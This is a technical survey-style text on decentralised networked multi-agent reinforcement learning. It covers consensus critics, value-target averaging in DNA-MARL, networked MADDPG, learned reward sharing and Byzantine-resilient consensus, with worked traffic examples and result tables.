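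Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* that sensor networks and transport systems often have no central trainer to average the rewards, or that installing one would be expensive. A central trainer would also have to communicate with every agent and would give attackers a single target. *Value Propagation for Decentralized Networked Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps rewards local because they reveal each agent's goal.

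Zhang and colleagues' networked multi-agent MDP assumes that every agent sees the full state and the joint action, but only its own reward. The graph may change over time. Each agent has an actor for its own actions and a critic Q(s, a; ω_i) = ω_i·φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features that all agents share. In the form given in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agent i repeats four steps:

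1. It computes its error δ_i = r_i − μ_i + Q(s′, a′; ω_i) − Q(s, a; ω_i), where r_i is its private reward and μ_i a running average of that reward.
2. It updates its critic locally: ω̃_i = ω_i + β δ_i φ(s, a).
3. It sends ω̃_i to its neighbours and takes a weighted average of what it holds and receives: ω_i = Σ_j c_ij ω̃_j.
4. It compares the value of the joint action with the average value over its own alternatives, and makes its action more likely if the difference is positive.

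The consensus step gives each agent an estimate of the whole team's value. As when agents average log-odds, symmetric weights preserve the mean, here the mean ω̄ of all the parameters. The local updates are linear, so their mean is

ω̄′ = ω̄ + β (r̄ − μ̄ + ω̄·φ(s′, a′) − ω̄·φ(s, a)) φ(s, a)

where r̄ is the team's average reward. A central critic that saw r̄ would make exactly this update. No agent computes it, but every agent follows it as long as the critics stay close together.

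In the traffic example, suppose each critic has so far learned only from its own reward, so the three agents value holding cars back at −3, 3 and 12. The agents now repeatedly average their values with their neighbors', with a weight of 1/3 on each edge and the rest on their own value.

| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 7.33 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 4 | 6.22 |
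| 10 | 3.87 | 4 | 4.13 |

After two rounds A's estimate is positive, so A's actor starts to favour holding cars back, although A still loses by it.

During training, a local update between consecutive rounds pulls each critic's estimate back towards its private reward. If each estimate moves a tenth of the way back before every round, the three settle at 2.75, 4 and 5.25. If each moves a hundredth of the way, they settle at 3.85, 4 and 4.15. The convergence proof therefore requires learning rates that shrink towards zero. The actors' rates must shrink faster than the critics', so that the critics can keep up with the changing policies. The proof covers only critics that are linear in their features, as these are.

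Zhang and colleagues' second algorithm uses a critic V(s) that depends only on the state and a separate model of the team's average reward. The agents average the parameters of both. Researchers still use the original method as a baseline, for example in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*.

This scheme protects privacy less than it seems to. On the line, A receives messages only from B, so A's parameters after each consensus step are an average of two vectors that B already has. When A sends its next update, B can subtract those parameters to find how much A's reward model changed. B also knows the state, the joint action and the shared features, so if it knows the learning rate it can solve for A's reward exactly.

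### When each agent sees only its own observation

Averaging parameters works because all the critics have the same input. If agent i's critic is instead V(o_i; ω_i), each agent applies the same parameter to a different input. Suppose A earns 6 when it observes 1 and nothing when it observes 0, while B earns 6 when it observes 0 and nothing when it observes 1. A's one-step critic learns the values 0 and 6 for observations 0 and 1, and B's learns 6 and 0. The average of the two critics is 3 for both observations, but the team's average reward is 6 when A observes 1 and B observes 0, and 0 in the opposite case.

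Neural networks add a second problem, because averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, a network that computes w₁w₂x outputs x with weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but with the average of those weights, (0, 0), it always outputs 0.

One remedy is to give all the critics nearly the same input, as Zhaikhan and colleagues do by spreading beliefs alongside the critic parameters. In *Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025), the agents instead average numbers that refer to the same moment. The paper's model, the networked dynamic partially observable Markov game (ND-POMG), is a POSG with a communication graph G_k that changes with each communication round k. Each round, the environment draws the graph's edges uniformly at random from all edge sets of a fixed size. The agents see only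 their own observations and rewards, but their goal is to maximise the team's average reward.

In Varela and colleagues' method, DNA-MARL, the agents send nothing during an episode. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent plays an episode and stores its own observations, actions and rewards.
2. For every step t, it computes a target y_t = r + γ V(o′; ω⁻) from its own reward r and next observation o′, using a delayed copy ω⁻ of its critic.
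3. The agents average these targets with their neighbours for K rounds, which gives each one an estimate ȳ_t of the team's value at step t.
4. Each agent moves its critic's output V(o_t) towards ȳ_t, and makes its action more likely if ȳ_t is greater than V(o_t).
5. Every few episodes, the agents also average the parameters of their actors and critics.

In the example with opposite rewards, suppose A and B each independently observe 0 or 1 with equal probability. A's critic learns the team's expected reward given what A sees, which is 4.5 for observation 1 and 1.5 for observation 0. B's critic learns the reverse. The fifth step would undo this, because averaging the two critics gives 3 for everything again. Varela and colleagues note that averaging parameters requires agents with the same observation and action spaces. That isn't enough here, because the same observation must also mean the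 same thing to both agents. The actors would still learn from the averaged targets, so they would not go back to pursuing only their own rewards.

In the main tests, the agents communicated for five rounds, with a single edge connecting two agents in each. With three agents, each round halves the sum of squared differences from the mean on average, so about 3 per cent remains after five rounds.

Varela and colleagues ran six simulated tasks in which agents see only part of the scene. In three foraging tasks, agents must combine their strength to pick up fruit, and only those that pick it up earn a reward. In the other three tasks, two agents guard a target from an adversary, three agents spread out over landmarks, and three agents chase a faster prey, with a reward only for the one that catches it. The table gives each method's best average return during training, over ten runs. The central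 critic received every agent's observations and rewards.

| Task | Central critic | DNA-MARL | Zhang and colleagues' method | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Guarding | 17.39 | 17.68 | 16.46 | 16.30 |
| Spreading out | −92.19 | −91.96 | −93.49 | −94.39 |
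| Chasing | 26.63 | 26.09 | 19.63 | 19.10 |

DNA-MARL came close to the central critic in every task. Averaging critic parameters without averaging targets did worse than no messages in all three foraging tasks, as the example above suggests. Part of that gap may come from the model of the team's reward, which each agent in this baseline also has to learn from partial information. In the ablation study, which isolates the effect of the targets better, averaging targets as well as critic parameters improved the results in four of the six tasks.

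The version based on Q-learning gained much less. It beat agents without messages by 0.02 to 0.09 in foraging, but lost to them in guarding and spreading out. In the chase it scored 15.8, against 15.5 without messages and 23.3 for a centrally trained method. In the ablations, averaging the targets made foraging worse, and the benefit came from averaging parameters. Varela and colleagues suspect that the best policy in foraging is for each agent to walk to the nearest fruit and ignore the others.

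The code for one competing method was unavailable, so a centrally trained method was used as a stand-in and described as an upper bound. The stand-in scored 0.48 in easy foraging, where agents without messages scored 0.86, so its score is poor evidence of how the competing method would have performed.

### Networked MADDPG

*Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* applies the same idea to MADDPG, an established method whose critics take everyone's observations and actions as input during training. In the decentralised version, each critic takes only its own agent's observation, along with everyone's actions. The actor proposes a joint action from the same observation. The agent carries out its own part and uses the rest as a guess at its teammates' actions.

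The researchers tried two ways to bring the critics closer together. Hard consensus replaces each critic with a weighted average over its neighbourhood. Soft consensus adds a penalty to each critic's loss for differing from its neighbours. They tested both on teams of 2 to 10 agents that had to cover landmarks without colliding. Neither did better than the decentralised version without messages. Standard MADDPG was ahead with two or three agents, about equal but slower with four or five, and unstable with ten. Hard consensus was also unstable with ten agents, and raising the total weight on the other agents from 0.001 to 0.05 made it unstable with three agents and kept it from converging with more.

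This is a poor test of consensus. Every agent received the same reward, so there was no private reward to spread, and the agents also observed the positions of all the landmarks and each other. Zhang and colleagues had already noted that agents with identical rewards can estimate the team's value locally without exchanging anything. The usual weight of 0.001 was also so small that, with three agents, it takes about 460 consensus steps to halve the differences between critics.

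The paper restricts communication to training "without loss of generality", which is correct for the model because messages at execution can count as actions and observations. In A–B–C, a designer could give A and B an extra action that sets a bit in their neighbour's next observation, and under the best policy C would then be right with probability 0.896. If the graph changes, its current edges become part of the hidden state.

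The algorithm might not find this policy. During training, every critic receives all agents' true actions. If messages are actions, C's critic would receive A's message directly, although C has no link to A and would not receive it at execution. The agents would also have to discover a code, and as with other learned messages, learning may never start. The algorithm uses continuous actions, so a one-bit message would require further changes. The experiments include no messages at execution, so they do not show whether the algorithm would find the policy.

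### Sharing rewards instead of values

Neighbours can also exchange the rewards themselves. In Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, agent i gives a fraction w_ij of its reward to each neighbour j and keeps the rest, so its fractions sum to one. It then learns from

r_i^w = Σ_j w_ji r_j

where the sum covers i itself and its neighbours. Sharing moves rewards around without changing their total. One policy chooses the fractions and learns to raise the team's total reward, while another chooses the actions and learns from the shared reward. The two learn in turns.

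In the traffic example, A could pass on some of its loss of 3 to B, and B could give A its gain of 3, which would make holding cars back worthwhile for A. C's gain of 12 can't reach A because rewards move only one hop, whereas repeated averaging would carry it further. Yi and colleagues assume that an agent's reward depends directly only on its own and its neighbours' actions, so more distant agents affect that reward only through later states.

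Their simplest test is a prisoner's dilemma in a corridor. Two agents start on either side of a goal in the middle, and each has its own goal farther away at its end. Selfish agents both go for the middle, where only one can win, and average a return of about 0.5. With sharing, one agent first gives away its whole reward. Neither agent then has a reason to take the middle goal, and both learn to walk to their own ends, for a return close to 1.

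The larger tests have moving agents or changing traffic. In the "jungle", which has 20 agents, an agent gets a reward of 1 for eating food and 2 for attacking another agent, who loses 4. In the traffic tasks, each agent controls a junction, and the score is the average number of red lights at which a vehicle waits per junction, so lower is better. The bounds are rough estimates of the best possible score.

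| Task | Learned sharing | Fixed fractions | No sharing | Zhang and colleagues' method | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle, reward per step | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.95 |
| Grid of 36 junctions, red lights | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 33 junctions in Shenzhen, red lights | 1.71 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 7.63 | 1.50 |

The comparison with agents that do not share is the fairest, since they use the same action policy. On the grid, most junctions kept less of their own reward during the two rush periods. In the jungle, agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method mostly stayed away from the food to avoid attacks. That method averages the critics' parameters, although each agent sees only its surroundings and its neighbours keep changing.

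Some of these messages continue after training. The action policy takes the incoming fractions and the neighbours' observations as inputs, so the agents still need the graph at execution.

### False messages

All these methods rely on neighbours to send correct values. Suppose that in the first round of the traffic example, a fault on the link from C to B changes C's value from 12 to 102. B's new estimate is then 34 instead of 4. If every later message is correct, the agents converge to 14 instead of 4. If the link delivers 102 in every round, A and B both converge to 102.

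Many defences discard the most extreme values before averaging, but when rewards differ between agents, an extreme value may be correct. If B dropped the highest and lowest of the three honest values, it would keep 3 and lose C's 12, which is the main reason to hold cars back. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identify two further problems. False values within the accepted range still shift the average. Agents also discard different values, so the weights are no longer symmetric and averaging no longer preserves the mean. The agents then end up only near the parameters they would have learned without the attack.

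Byzantine faults can take any form, including deliberate lies. If the agents themselves can lie, learning the best policies is impossible in general. Only C knows its reward, so if C falsely reports a gain of 12, no other agent can check the claim. Lee and Panagou therefore assume that all agents are honest and that an attacker can alter or drop at most F transmissions per step across the whole network.

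Honest agents can check messages by comparing copies. Each agent sends its updated parameters to its neighbours, which relay them one hop further. Agent i may receive several copies of agent k's message, one directly if they are neighbours and one through each neighbour they have in common. It accepts the most frequent version if at least r − F copies agree, and ignores k otherwise. It then uses the accepted values in the usual consensus step.

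The graph must meet three conditions, which Lee and Panagou call (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundancy with r > 2F:

- Some pairs of agents have at least r routes between them, counting a direct link and each common neighbour as one route, and these pairs connect the whole team.
- Every other pair has at most r − 2F − 1 routes.
- r is greater than 2F.

With F = 1 and r = 3, an agent needs two matching copies to accept a message. The attacker can forge only one copy, so agents in a pair with three routes always receive at least two correct copies, while agents in a pair with no routes receive at most one forged copy, too few to accept. The second condition rules out pairs with one or two routes. With two routes, an attacker could corrupt one copy on the way from k to i and none on the way back, so k would accept i's message but i would reject k's. The weights would again be asymmetric.

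On the line A–B–C, every pair has one route, so r is 1 and the method cannot tolerate even one false message. A triangle has two routes per pair, which is still too few. Four agents that are all linked to each other have three routes per pair, so four is the smallest team that can tolerate one false message.

Lee and Panagou give a general construction in which r central agents are linked to everyone and the rest only to them. For ten agents, this takes 24 of the 45 possible edges when F = 1 and 35 when F = 2. Relaying also increases communication. In the F = 1 network, the two-hop method sends 354 sets of parameters per step, compared with 48 for ordinary consensus. The condition is quick to check, though, because squaring the adjacency matrix counts common neighbours. The condition that most earlier defences need is coNP-complete to check, so no efficient method is known.

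When the conditions hold, the critics and reward models converge to the same parameters as without the attack, however the attack varies over time. The policies converge to a stable point of attack-free learning, which may be only a local optimum.

Lee and Panagou tested the method on ten agents that had to form a circle around a landmark, using neural networks instead of the linear critics in the proof. The attacker corrupted one or two links at agent 1 by adding an offset to the parameters. The team using the method learned as well as one that was not under attack, while teams with no defence, or with defences that trim or project the received values, received less reward.

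The method assumes, as Zhang and colleagues did, that every agent sees the full state and the joint action. In the experiment, each agent knew the positions and velocities of all ten agents. The filter only compares copies, so agents with partial observations could apply it to DNA-MARL's value targets, though the convergence proof would not cover that case. They would also need a denser graph than Varela and colleagues used, because with one edge per round no message can arrive by two routes.
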